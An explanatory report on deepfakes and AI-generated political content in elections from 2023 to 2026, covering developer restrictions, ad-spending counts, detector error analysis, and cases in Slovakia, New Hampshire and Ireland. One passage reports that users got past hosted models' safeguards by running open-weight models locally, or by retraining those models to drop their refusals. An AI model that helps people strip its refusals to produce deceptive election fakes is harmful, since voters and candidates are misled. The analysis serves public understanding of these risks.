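# Deepfakes and AI-Generated Political Content in Elections, and Developer Restrictions on Candidate-Related Uses

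## What AI-generated political content is and where a developer can restrict it

AI-generated political content is text, images, audio or video about candidates, parties or voting that someone made wholly or partly with generative AI. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from huge collections of existing material and produces new material on request. Such political content includes a fundraising email that a chatbot drafted and a forged recording of a candidate admitting to bribery. Developers, the companies that build the AI models, restrict some of these uses by banning them in their terms of use, training models to refuse certain requests, filtering what the models produce and closing the accounts of people who break the rules.

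The best-known kind of AI-generated political content is the deepfake, a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The word first referred to pornographic videos with celebrities' faces pasted in. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) extended it to highly realistic digital forgery in general. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, which draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, list four competing meanings, ranging from non-consensual images of a person to anything made with generative AI. A tracker that uses the widest meaning counts both a candidate's AI-voiced holiday greeting and a forged confession as deepfakes.

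A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI. Paris and Donovan (2019) coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* for manipulations that need only ordinary editing software, or none, such as slowing footage, hiring a lookalike, or passing off film of one event as film of another. In 2020 somebody slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, so that she seemed drunk (Media Manipulation Casebook, *Cheap fake*). In India an editor cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024).

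### Synthetic, deceptive, hostile

Public debate about this material tends to conflate whether it is synthetic, whether it is deceptive, and whether it is hostile to the person shown. The slowed Pelosi clip is deceptive and hostile but was made without AI. In a case Kapoor and Narayanan also describe, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages at meet-and-greets and had a clone of his voice read them aloud. The audio was synthetic but not hostile, and it did not deceive voters because he told them what he was doing. Indian campaigns used AI to dub candidates' speeches into other languages. A listener may wrongly conclude that the candidate speaks Tamil, but the message is the candidate's own.

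AI-generated parody is hostile but usually fools few people. During the 2026 Republican Senate primary in Texas, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, published a video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the dancers move unnaturally, people in the background have no faces, and the video ends with a disclaimer. Viewers can understand the message that Cornyn is too friendly with Democrats without believing that the dance took place.

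The hard cases involve realistic content, such as an 85-second video released in March 2026 by the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Senate Republicans' campaign arm. In it, an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee in Texas, reads out Talarico's old social media posts. The posts are real, but the committee added remarks between them, including "So true, so true" and "Should have been a preacher," according to the transcript in its press release. CNN's Dale found no evidence that Talarico had made such comments (*Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, 2026). The words "AI GENERATED" stay in a corner of the screen for almost the whole video, mostly in small, faint type.

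A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the committee had merely visualised the candidate's real words. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, called the video deceptive because he had missed the label on first viewing and thought that seeing a candidate read the posts "lands differently" from the posts themselves. *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, goes further and describes the video as apparently made to deceive. The critics are plainly right about the invented remarks, which attribute to Talarico things he is not known to have said. The rest of the dispute is about how the video presents his real posts. The fake Talarico is proud of them, which may give viewers a false idea of how the real one talks about them.

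Deceptive AI content can also flatter a candidate. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reports that Crockett's own Senate campaign used AI to enlarge a crowd in one of its ads. Her campaign would not give Texas reporters a direct answer about it.

Researchers classify this content in different ways. Daepp and colleagues sort portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal is promotional or derogatory. They reserve the word "deepfake" for derogatory portrayals in which the use of AI is hidden. Kapoor and Narayanan sort uses of AI by apparent intent, and judged that 39 of the 78 in their sample had no deceptive purpose. The Talarico video doesn't fit neatly into either scheme. Under the broader definition, which covers any realistic but false depiction, it is a deepfake with or without its label. That definition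 is better suited to studying developers, because a developer that receives a request for such a video cannot know whether the user will label it.

### From request to voter

Suppose a campaign staffer wants a video of an opponent reading old posts. The staffer types a request into an application, perhaps a chatbot or a video-making website. The application may belong to the model's developer or to another company that pays to send requests to the model. The model generates the video, and the application returns it to the staffer. The staffer adds a caption and perhaps a label, then posts the video on a social platform or buys airtime for it from a broadcaster or streaming service. Voters see it there or see a copy that someone has shared without the caption.

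The developer has the most options before the file leaves its servers. It can forbid the use in its terms, require an identifiable account, and refuse the request or automatically rewrite it, for instance to remove the politician's name before it reaches the model. It can also check the finished video before releasing it and add signed metadata or an invisible watermark recording that AI made the file. Small obstacles sometimes reduce use. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that use of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs fell after the company began charging a dollar a month. The fee was trivial, but a payment ties a clone to a named person. Once the file is out, the developer can close the account and hope that the metadata or watermark survives. Daepp and colleagues warn that every existing kind of watermark is easy to remove, though they expect many creators to leave a default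 visible one in place.

When content is generated, the developer knows that it is synthetic and can often tell from the request whether the portrayal is hostile. It knows less about whether anyone will be deceived, because that depends largely on the caption, label and audience, which come later. A rule against deception therefore has to restrict something the developer can observe at this stage, such as realistic images of named candidates. Any such restriction will block some parody and miss some fraud.

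Platforms see more of the context, including the caption, the account's history and how the file spreads, and they can label, demote or remove it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from most lawsuits over what users post and over good-faith removal. Chesney and Citron argued that protection from lawsuits over users' posts should depend on a platform's taking reasonable steps against illegal uses. Much political material spreads where platforms can see little of it. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* points to WhatsApp and Telegram, whose design limits oversight, and campaigns can also pay influencers and content farms to post for them.

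The law mostly regulates the people who make or distribute the content. No US federal statute deals specifically with AI-generated political ads. Four states prohibit certain uses and 27 more require some form of disclosure, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, also describes disclaimer rules as the most common kind. Texas has one of the stricter laws. Since 2019, it has been a crime there to make and distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive and to hurt a candidate or sway the result. The penalty is up to a year in jail. The NRSC released its Talarico video months before the November vote, outside that 30-day window.

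Chesney and Citron argued against a general ban on political deepfakes. It would expose people who parody office-holders to prosecution and encourage officials to enforce it selectively. US courts would probably also strike it down, because the Supreme Court has held that speech does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Narrower laws against fraud or defamation avoid that problem, but they can be enforced only if the maker can be identified and is within a court's reach. A foreign operator using anonymising software may meet neither condition.

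### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer can control a request only if the request reaches it. A generative model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn a request into text, pictures or sound. With a hosted model, that file stays on servers belonging to the developer or a vendor. Users send requests to the server and receive the results from it, so whoever runs the server can inspect, log, alter or refuse each request.

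With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file. Anyone with a suitable computer can download it and run it at home, and the request never leaves the machine. The developer can still train the model to refuse some requests before release and attach a licence that forbids certain uses. It cannot see whether anyone obeys the licence, and a skilled user can retrain the model to drop the refusals. (If a vendor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the vendor can see the requests, though the original developer generally cannot.)

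Developers have disagreed for years about releasing model weights, partly because of the risk of misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that OpenAI held back its most capable GPT-2 language models in 2019, citing misinformation among its main reasons. They also recall that Meta's release of the far more powerful LLaMA in 2023 led to predictions of a flood of false content, but they saw no evidence of one.

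Open weights make displacement easy, meaning that a user refused by one tool can get the same result from another. Technologists told Daepp and colleagues that they got around the safeguards on hosted models by running open models locally, and the researchers add that this work led to easy-to-use software for people with less skill. Chesney and Citron had expected deepfakes to be hard to contain because they need mainly knowledge and data, which can be copied freely. Governments can slow the spread of a technology that needs something scarce and tangible, such as plutonium. A refused user may not need AI at all. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for each of the 39 deceptive items in their sample, an editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most.

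Still, displacement is incomplete. The ElevenLabs fee reduced use even though free alternatives existed, and Daepp and colleagues found that safeguards held back casual users rather than technically skilled or well-funded ones. The effect of a refusal therefore depends a good deal on the user's skill and resources.

### Influence operations and the liar's dividend

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Some operations use deepfakes. The Brennan Center describes a former Florida deputy sheriff, now working from Russia, who helped produce fabricated videos during the 2024 US campaign, including one that falsely accused the Democratic vice-presidential nominee, Tim Walz, of assault. Operations also use AI for more routine tasks. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that the US Justice Department disrupted in September 2024, promoted some of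 its websites with AI-made advertisements, according to the Atlantic Council (2024).

In Taiwan, the people who track such operations worried most about volume. An operator can have a chatbot reword one message hundreds of times so that neither readers nor spam filters notice the copying, a technique researchers call AIPasta. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which junk traffic crowds out real visitors to a website. A restriction written only for deepfakes would not cover this technique, because it doesn't fake anyone's face or voice.

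The liar's dividend is the benefit a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron, who named it, reasoned that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because people who know that video can be forged are more likely to believe a politician who calls a real one fake. Educating voters about deepfakes may therefore also help politicians who lie, and researchers have since tested this possibility in experiments. Training a model to refuse requests doesn't help, because a politician can call a recording fake without using AI. Provenance marks on AI output help only a little, since a missing mark could mean that the recording is real or that someone removed the mark. Certifying genuine recordings as they are made would help more.

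### From the fears of 2024 to the midterms of 2026

In January 2024, with more than 60 countries due to vote that year, the World Economic Forum ranked AI-generated misinformation among the main threats to global stability. In February, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord promising "reasonable precautions" against deceptive election content, as quoted in PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The year went better than feared. ANSA's *No AI disinformation apocalypse in 2024 says study* (2025) reports that a Munich Security Conference study called AI's impact so far "negligible". According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security found no measurable change to any result in the elections it studied before the American one; in the American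 election it counted more viral AI falsehoods than elsewhere, but still a moderate number. The most notorious American fake was a robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. It cost a dollar and took 20 minutes to make, and PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* notes that nobody repeated it. By the 2026 midterms, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool, often used openly. Campaigns and outside groups had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads by October 11, according to the count Solender cites. That is a small amount compared with the total for all campaign advertising, which Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) puts at more than $10 billion.

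### What each kind of evidence can answer

Counts of AI-generated political ads show roughly how common they are and who is spending on them, but these counts are minimums. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its staff find AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for telltale visuals, so they can miss a polished fake without a label. Counts also don't measure whether any voter believed what an ad depicted.

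Individual cases are better for learning how a fake came about, what it cost and what happened to its maker than for learning what is typical, since reporters write up the striking ones and lists differ. The database behind Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis had 78 entries for 2024, while a German Marshall Fund list that began a few months earlier had 133. Measuring effects on voters requires experiments, in which researchers show a fake to some participants but not others, then compare their beliefs or voting intentions. This isolates the effect of the fake, but the setting is artificial because participants pay attention when researchers ask them to.

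Outside testers can check a developer's restrictions by sending its model forbidden requests and recording how many it refuses. The result applies only to those requests on that date. Developers' reports on refusals and banned accounts are the main source on what real users attempt, but developers decide what to publish, and their records cover only activity on their own servers. Neither source shows whether refused users switch to another tool, so the best evidence on that comes from asking the people who make the content.

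## How much AI content campaigns produce

The main count of AI ads in the 2026 midterms comes from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a Wesleyan University research group that tracks political advertising on television and online. Its first tally, published in late May, listed 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, 20 of which had first aired since the start of April. The list had grown to 164 ads by early September and, as Solender reports, to 220 by 11 October.

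| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads from pro-Republican sponsors | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | over 80% | over 70% |

The October percentages come from Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, and from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

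The dollar figures are the ad-tracking company AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors paid to show the ads, not what the ads cost to make. They include all the spending on showing an ad, even if AI supplied only part of its content. Average spending per ad was about $600,000 in May and about $620,000 in October, so nearly all the growth in the total came from an increase in the number of ads on the list.

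These sums are small by the standards of American campaigns. In late May, the known AI ads made up about 1 percent of the just under $2 billion in ad spending on congressional and governors' races. The $80 million counted in September was less than 2.7 percent of total spending. That figure uses the nearest available total, $2.98 billion through 9 August (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), and sponsors kept buying ads in the four weeks between the two dates. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that the total for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October. The $137 million counted by 11 October is about 2 percent of that, but the share on that date was probably a little higher because the $7 billion includes two more weeks of heavy spending.

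After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave that amount as the final figure and attributed 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Deck credits an article from Poynter, a journalism institute, but doesn't say who did the counting, so the figure may not be part of the Wesleyan series. If it is, AI ads accounted for just under 2 percent of the $10 billion or more that Dale Leal reported for all campaign advertising.

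Deck also puts the 2026 total at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. That implies campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on AI ads in 2024, roughly a tenth of what sponsors spent on the average AI ad in 2026. Use has clearly grown, but the multiple is hard to believe. In May 2026, the Wesleyan researchers described their tracking of AI ads as new, and a count from before anybody searched this way will be very low.

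### How the search method skews the list

The Wesleyan team finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, and each method favours some ads over others. Reporters write about ads that show a well-known person doing something outrageous. Michael Franz, a co-director of the project, cited an ad from the Maine governor's race in which a Republican candidate holds a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. Franz said that the team catches obvious deepfakes like this one but misses subtler uses of AI. The team may not notice an artificial crowd behind a real candidate.

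Searching for disclaimers finds most of the AI ads that have one but misses all the others, so the true share without a disclaimer is probably higher than 69 percent. If the team's September list included every AI ad with a disclaimer (about 51) but only half of those without one (about 113 of 226), the full total would be 277 ads, 82 percent of them without a disclaimer.

The team also searched harder as the year went on. In May its coders had only just begun to check ads themselves, and by September they were watching for AI visuals in general as well as deepfakes. This extra effort must explain some of the fivefold growth between the two counts. It must also explain some of the rise in the undisclosed share, because the coders are the most likely to find an AI ad that neither its sponsor nor a reporter has identified.

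The September list contained about 131 pro-Republican ads and 18 pro-Democratic ones. Missed ads are unlikely to explain this gap, since the researchers would have to have missed over a hundred more pro-Democratic ads than pro-Republican ones. The New York Times passage that Political Wire quotes suggests that Republicans use AI more because it lets them show their opponents next to polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

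The totals also combine very different kinds of ad. Solender describes one from the Republican candidate for governor of New York in which an AI-generated Tooth Fairy complains that she can no longer afford her job. He also describes a series, with no AI disclosure, that shows the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. Only the Ossoff ads put a real person into a fabricated scene. The published totals don't separate the two kinds, so they don't show how many of the ads were deepfakes or how many a ban on realistic images of candidates would have stopped.

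### What candidates publish themselves

Campaigns also publish a great deal that they never pay to broadcast. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) looked for AI in the text and still images on candidates' websites, in their X posts and in their campaign emails. They started with 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025 for offices from mayor to US senator, and found 8,171 campaign websites and 4,246 X accounts, some only in web archives. From these and an archive of political emails, they collected 29,996 text samples and 104,562 images, nearly all of the images from X. They left out video, so their material hardly overlaps with the ads on the Wesleyan list.

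The researchers checked the text with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a passage AI wrote. It flagged 7.6 percent of the samples: 8.2 percent of those from X, 7.5 percent of those from websites and 3.7 percent of the emails. The total includes passages labelled "mixed" as well as "AI", so it may include human drafts that a chatbot reworked. The researchers checked the images with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which classified 6.1 percent as AI-generated.

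The text figure is the more reliable of the two. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite independent tests in which Pangram rarely mistook human writing for AI. But Pangram works best on passages of more than 100 words, and most of the X posts are shorter, so the 8.2 percent figure for them is less reliable than the figure for websites. Campaigns don't stand out as heavy users, since a study the researchers cite found AI text in 9 percent of American newspaper articles.

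To compare candidates, the researchers gave each a score from 0 to 1. They averaged Pangram's ratings of the candidate's text, giving longer passages more weight, and calculated the share of images that the model flagged. They then combined the two results, weighting them by the number of passages and images. For example, a candidate with 20 passages that average 0.10 and 80 images, four of them flagged, would score 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.06, close to the actual average in most races in 2024.

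By this measure about 97 percent of the candidates with usable material show some AI content. That number means little, because Pangram almost never gives a passage exactly zero. The averages are more informative:

| Office | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Candidates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State house | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.076 | 440 |
| State senate | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.089 | 72 |
| US House | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.135 | 12 |
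| Mayor | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 72 |
| Governor | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 4 |
| Attorney general | 0.006 | 0.057 | 0.003 | 2 |

The rise from 2024 to 2025 is statistically significant for the US House and for both kinds of state chamber. The House increase is large but based on only 12 candidates in six special elections. The state figures cover more candidates, but 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024 and only two did in 2025, along with special elections elsewhere, so the rise could reflect differences between places rather than a change over time. The number of mayoral candidates stayed between 72 and 76 a year, and their average score doubled in 2024 and then levelled off.

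### The image detector's errors

Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures from an earlier study, *Synthetic Politics* (2025), in which Zhiyi Chen and colleagues examined posts on X about the 2024 presidential election. According to the earlier study's labels, half the pictures were AI-generated. The detector's results matched those labels for 78.3 percent of the pictures. AI images that it missed made up 16.5 percent of the sample, and ordinary images that it wrongly flagged made up 5.2 percent. The researchers concluded that the detector is cautious about flagging images as AI-generated.

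However, both error figures are shares of all 340 images, and only the 170 ordinary images could produce a false positive. The 5.2 percent figure therefore means that the detector wrongly flagged about 18 of those 170, or a little over 10 percent. It also missed about 56 of the 170 AI images, or a third.

A detector that wrongly flags 10 percent of ordinary images would flag about 10 percent of a collection with no AI images in it. On the candidates' images it flagged only 6.1 percent. There is a standard way to correct a flagged share for errors of this kind. One subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate:

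(6.1 − 10.4) ÷ (67 − 10.4) = −0.08, or minus 8 percent.

The share of AI images can't be negative, so the detector must have a lower false positive rate on candidates' images than it had in the test. Chance in a small sample doesn't quite explain the difference, because the 95 percent confidence interval for 18 out of 170 starts slightly above 6.1 percent. A likelier reason is that candidates post more plain photographs and fewer memes and edited pictures than ordinary users arguing about a presidential election.

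The true share of AI images depends heavily on the false-positive rate for candidates' own images, which the test did not measure. If that rate is zero, the true share is about 9 percent, because the detector misses a third of AI images. The share falls to about 6 percent if the rate is 2 percent, and to about 2 percent if the rate is 5 percent. If the rate is 6.1 percent, every flagged image could be a false positive. The researchers call their estimates a lower bound on actual use. For images, that is true only if the detector misses more AI images than it flags ordinary ones by mistake. It did so in a sample that was half AI, but ordinary images probably far outnumber AI ones in candidates' feeds, so the detector has many more chances to flag one by mistake.

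The labels in the test are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues produced them with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had people check a sample of 2,000, which found 6.5 percent false positives and 1.6 percent false negatives. The test of GPT-5.4-mini therefore partly measures agreement between two OpenAI models. The newer model may be right when they disagree, and the test can't detect mistakes they share. If 1.6 percent of the "not AI" labels were wrong, about three of the 18 apparent false positives would be correct, lowering the false-positive rate to about 9 percent, still well above 6.1.

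The trend in the flagged share is more reliable than its level in any one year. A constant false-positive rate adds about the same amount to every year's figure, so a rise in the flagged share would still point to a real rise in AI use. It would understate that rise, since the detector catches only some of the additional AI images. But the false-positive rate may not be constant. If candidates began posting more polished graphics that resemble AI output, the flagged share would rise without any change in their use of AI. If newer image generators are harder to recognise, the detector would also miss part of a real increase. An increase from 2023 to 2025 is still likely, but its size is unknown because of these possible changes and the changing mix of elections.

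### Disclosure and spending records

Two of the researchers read 505 X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure of AI use, either from the candidate or from X. Some of the images were presumably ordinary pictures with nothing to disclose. But even if only 50 were AI-generated, finding no disclosures would make it unlikely that candidates disclose AI use more than about 6 percent of the time. A search of the website text found only one disclosure, a general statement that the site contained content created with AI.

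Many of the images may have needed no label, because most state disclosure laws cover only deceptive material. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not judge whether any image was deceptive, so their finding doesn't show illegal conduct.

Spending reports can't replace disclosure of AI content. The researchers had text or images to test from 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools. The tools reported most often were mainly for outreach and logistics, such as Prompt.io (18 candidates) and CallTime AI (17). Only four candidates had paid for a tool that generates images or other media, such as Midjourney or ElevenLabs. The detectors found no AI content from about half of the 129. Some of those candidates had probably bought software that doesn't generate text or images. Candidates who use free chatbots, meanwhile, have no expense to report.

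### Which candidates use more AI

Challengers' campaigns had higher AI scores than incumbents'. After adjustment for party, funding, type of office and state law, incumbents' scores were an estimated 20 percent lower, with a margin of error from 15 to 25 percent. The absolute gap is tiny, about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The data don't support the explanation that challengers use AI in place of staff because they have less money. Better-funded campaigns used very slightly more AI, and funding made about the same difference for incumbents as for challengers. False positives could account for part of the gap if challengers post more home-made graphics and the detector misclassifies them as AI.

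Republicans scored about 5 percent higher than Democrats, a barely significant difference. In the paid ads of 2026, by contrast, Republican sponsors outnumbered Democratic ones by about seven to one. The two comparisons cover different periods, and the ad counts also include party committees and outside groups. Still, the figures suggest that both parties use AI for routine writing and graphics at similar rates, but that Republicans are much more willing to use visible AI in paid ads.

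Candidates for Congress scored about 16 percent higher than candidates for state legislatures. Earlier research from the University of Texas at Austin, cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues, suggested that local candidates and consultants might be more likely than national campaigns to use generative AI. Both findings could be true, because local campaigns may use AI in ways that don't show up on their websites or X accounts.

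### State laws and the amount of AI content

Twenty-six states passed laws on AI in elections between 2019 and 2025. A simple comparison suggests that candidates in those states used more AI than candidates elsewhere. Their scores were about 6 percent higher where the law requires disclosure and about 15 percent higher where it prohibits certain uses. But states differ in many other ways, and legislators may have acted where AI was already spreading.

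Gueorguieva and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis within states, to test whether candidates' AI scores fell after their state's law took effect, relative to the change over the same years in states whose legal position stayed the same. Fourteen states had elections both before and after their law. Across all offices, the researchers found no association, with an estimated difference of −0.018 and a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023. They also found no clear association for state or municipal candidates separately. Federal candidates under a state law used less AI, with a difference of −0.035 and an interval from −0.064 to −0.005. The researchers describe this as a modest association and caution that it isn't evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

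The federal result deserves even less weight. A before-and-after comparison needs candidates from the same state in different years, but only 18 of the study's federal candidates ran in 2023 or 2025, while more than 900 ran in 2024. A state whose federal candidates all ran in 2024 can't show any change, so the estimate must depend on the few states where some of those 18 ran. The effect is also suspiciously large. If it is on the same scale as the yearly averages, it is more than half the average score of US House candidates in 2024. Laws that mostly target deceptive content in the last few months of a campaign are unlikely to halve the use of AI in all website text and images.

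The lack of an overall association is easier to believe, because these laws don't prohibit ordinary uses of AI, such as having a chatbot write a paragraph about road repairs. The researchers measured all the AI content they could detect, so a law could have stopped many deceptive fakes without visibly changing their scores. They did not measure deceptive content separately, and they left out video, the form in which deepfakes have attracted the most attention.

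### Ordinary users and lists of incidents

Much political AI imagery doesn't come from campaigns. In *Synthetic Politics*, Chen and colleagues estimated that about 12 percent of the images in ordinary users' posts about the 2024 presidential election were AI-generated, twice the share that Gueorguieva and colleagues found among candidates' images. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different models to detect AI images and the candidate figure is very uncertain. Chen and colleagues also found that when the most prolific spreaders of AI images posted them, the replies tended to be more positive and less toxic. Unlike campaigns, supporters don't file spending reports, and the Wesleyan count of ads would not include their posts.

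Before anyone made measurements on this scale, researchers mostly relied on lists of known incidents. One is Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which also includes some cheapfakes. The 78 deepfakes that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed came from another. Such lists are poor evidence of quantity because an item is included only if somebody notices it, recognises it as AI and thinks it worth reporting. A list of 78 items for the whole world in 2024 and a count of 220 ads in one country in 2026 suggest growth, but they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

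### What people who make the content report

Interviews can reveal uses of AI that detectors and incident lists would miss. Daepp and colleagues conducted the fullest set of interviews, in Taiwan and India. In India they interviewed people who make political content, including consultants and influencers. These creators mostly wanted to persuade, and many made their use of AI obvious because hiding it carried legal risks and could damage their reputations. In Taiwan they interviewed people who work against propaganda, such as fact-checkers and officials. These interviewees saw deception as one part of a wider effort to make certain opinions look more common than they are.

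Daepp and colleagues separate obvious from hidden uses of AI, and their terms include "soft fakes" and "deep roasts". Gueorguieva and colleagues describe soft fakes as content whose use of AI is deliberately obvious, and deep roasts as a way to mock candidates. The interviewees valued AI for its speed, especially in turning one message into several languages or formats.

The scheme helps interpret the American disclaimer figures. An ad without a disclaimer isn't necessarily hiding anything, as the Tooth Fairy example shows, so the 69 percent of ads without one in September includes some that no viewer would mistake for real footage. The Wesleyan figures don't show how many. Interviews also have weaknesses, since Daepp and colleagues spoke to people who were willing to talk about their work, and someone who makes forgeries for a client has good reason to decline or to describe the work favorably.

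American campaigns were wary of generative AI at first, according to a November 2025 study cited in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026). They had some reason to fear a backlash. In an experiment by Matthew Dempsey (2026), cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues, people rated a candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy when campaign material carried a notice that AI had helped to make it. A campaign that expects this reaction can avoid AI or use it without a notice, and the ad counts suggest that by 2026 many sponsors had chosen to leave the notice out.

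The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, says campaigns in 2024 used generative AI mainly to analyze data faster and draft materials, and ran a few bolder experiments in public. Three presidential candidates, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters chatbots that spoke as the candidate. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy bots, but Kennedy's returned using another company's model. The council warned that campaigns might be less restrained in the 2026 midterms.

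## Individual cases from elections between 2023 and 2026

Reporters and investigators have traced a few political fakes closely enough to learn who made them, how they spread and how quickly somebody exposed them, which counts of AI content don't show. In Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland, people who hid their names faked a politician's words. In Hungary and Texas, a governing party and two political groups openly published AI videos of their opponents.

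### Fakes by people who hid their names

An audio recording appeared in Slovakia on 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seems to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová, but the conversation never took place. According to *Fake Voices of Europe*, a case study by the press freedom organisation IPI, he appears to describe buying votes in Roma villages. The clip had poor sound, subtitles and a still picture of the pair. Tódová recalls in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* that she thought nobody could believe it.

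Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the clip spread on its first day. According to its metadata, the file was created shortly after 10 a.m. At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwarded the clip to his public Telegram channel from a private account called "Gabika Ha". Kőváry Sólymos traced the clip no further than that account, whose posts Harabin had forwarded 27 times before. Around 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted the clip on Facebook, where it reached far more people. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP counted more than 100,000 views there and another 30,000 on Instagram. The clip also spread by chain email, where views could not be counted.

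AFP began checking the clip 45 minutes after Marček's post and published its findings shortly before 10 p.m., but the correction met two obstacles. Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stay silent about the campaign for the last 48 hours before the vote. Also, as the security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*, Meta's rule against manipulated media then covered faked video but not faked audio. Facebook did mark the post as false that day based on AFP's work, but it was still on Marček's profile in November.

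Nobody has publicly identified the maker or the tool. On the same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure a victory for Progressive Slovakia. A Russian state news agency reported the accusation 22 minutes before Harabin's post. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's unit for such threats saw similarities between the accusation and the post but said he could not prove a connection.

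The people behind the New Hampshire robocall were easier to find. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in Joe Biden's cloned voice. Biden's name was not on the ballot, and his supporters were organising a write-in campaign. The voice told voters to "save your vote" for November, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). The state attorney general's office announced the next day, before the polls opened, that the voice appeared to be artificial.

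About a month later, Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the audio for $150. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning it and said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. Phillips's campaign denied involvement. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, had already traced the audio to the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs. According to Bloomberg, ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible.

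The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Both penalties were based on caller ID rules, because the calls had displayed the number of a former state Democratic official. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not recognised it.

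Soon after the calls, the FCC also ruled that a cloned voice counts as "artificial" under the existing law on robocalls. But the Brennan Center notes that political robocalls to landlines remain legal without the recipient's consent, whether or not they use a cloned voice, and that people over 65 use landlines disproportionately.

The Irish video was technically much better than the Slovak clip. It appeared on 21 October 2025, three days before the presidential election, and imitated a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. An AI copy of a newsreader announces that the independent candidate Catherine Connolly has withdrawn, and a fake Connolly confirms it. A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent then says that the election is cancelled and that her rival, Heather Humphreys, will become president automatically.

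Aidan O'Brien, who studies deepfakes at Dublin City University, said in RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake* that the maker had mixed genuine and generated footage and copied the studio and graphics accurately. The voices also pronounced Irish names correctly, which suggested to him that the maker was not a foreigner. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, found the video so realistic that he checked whether other news sites had the story.

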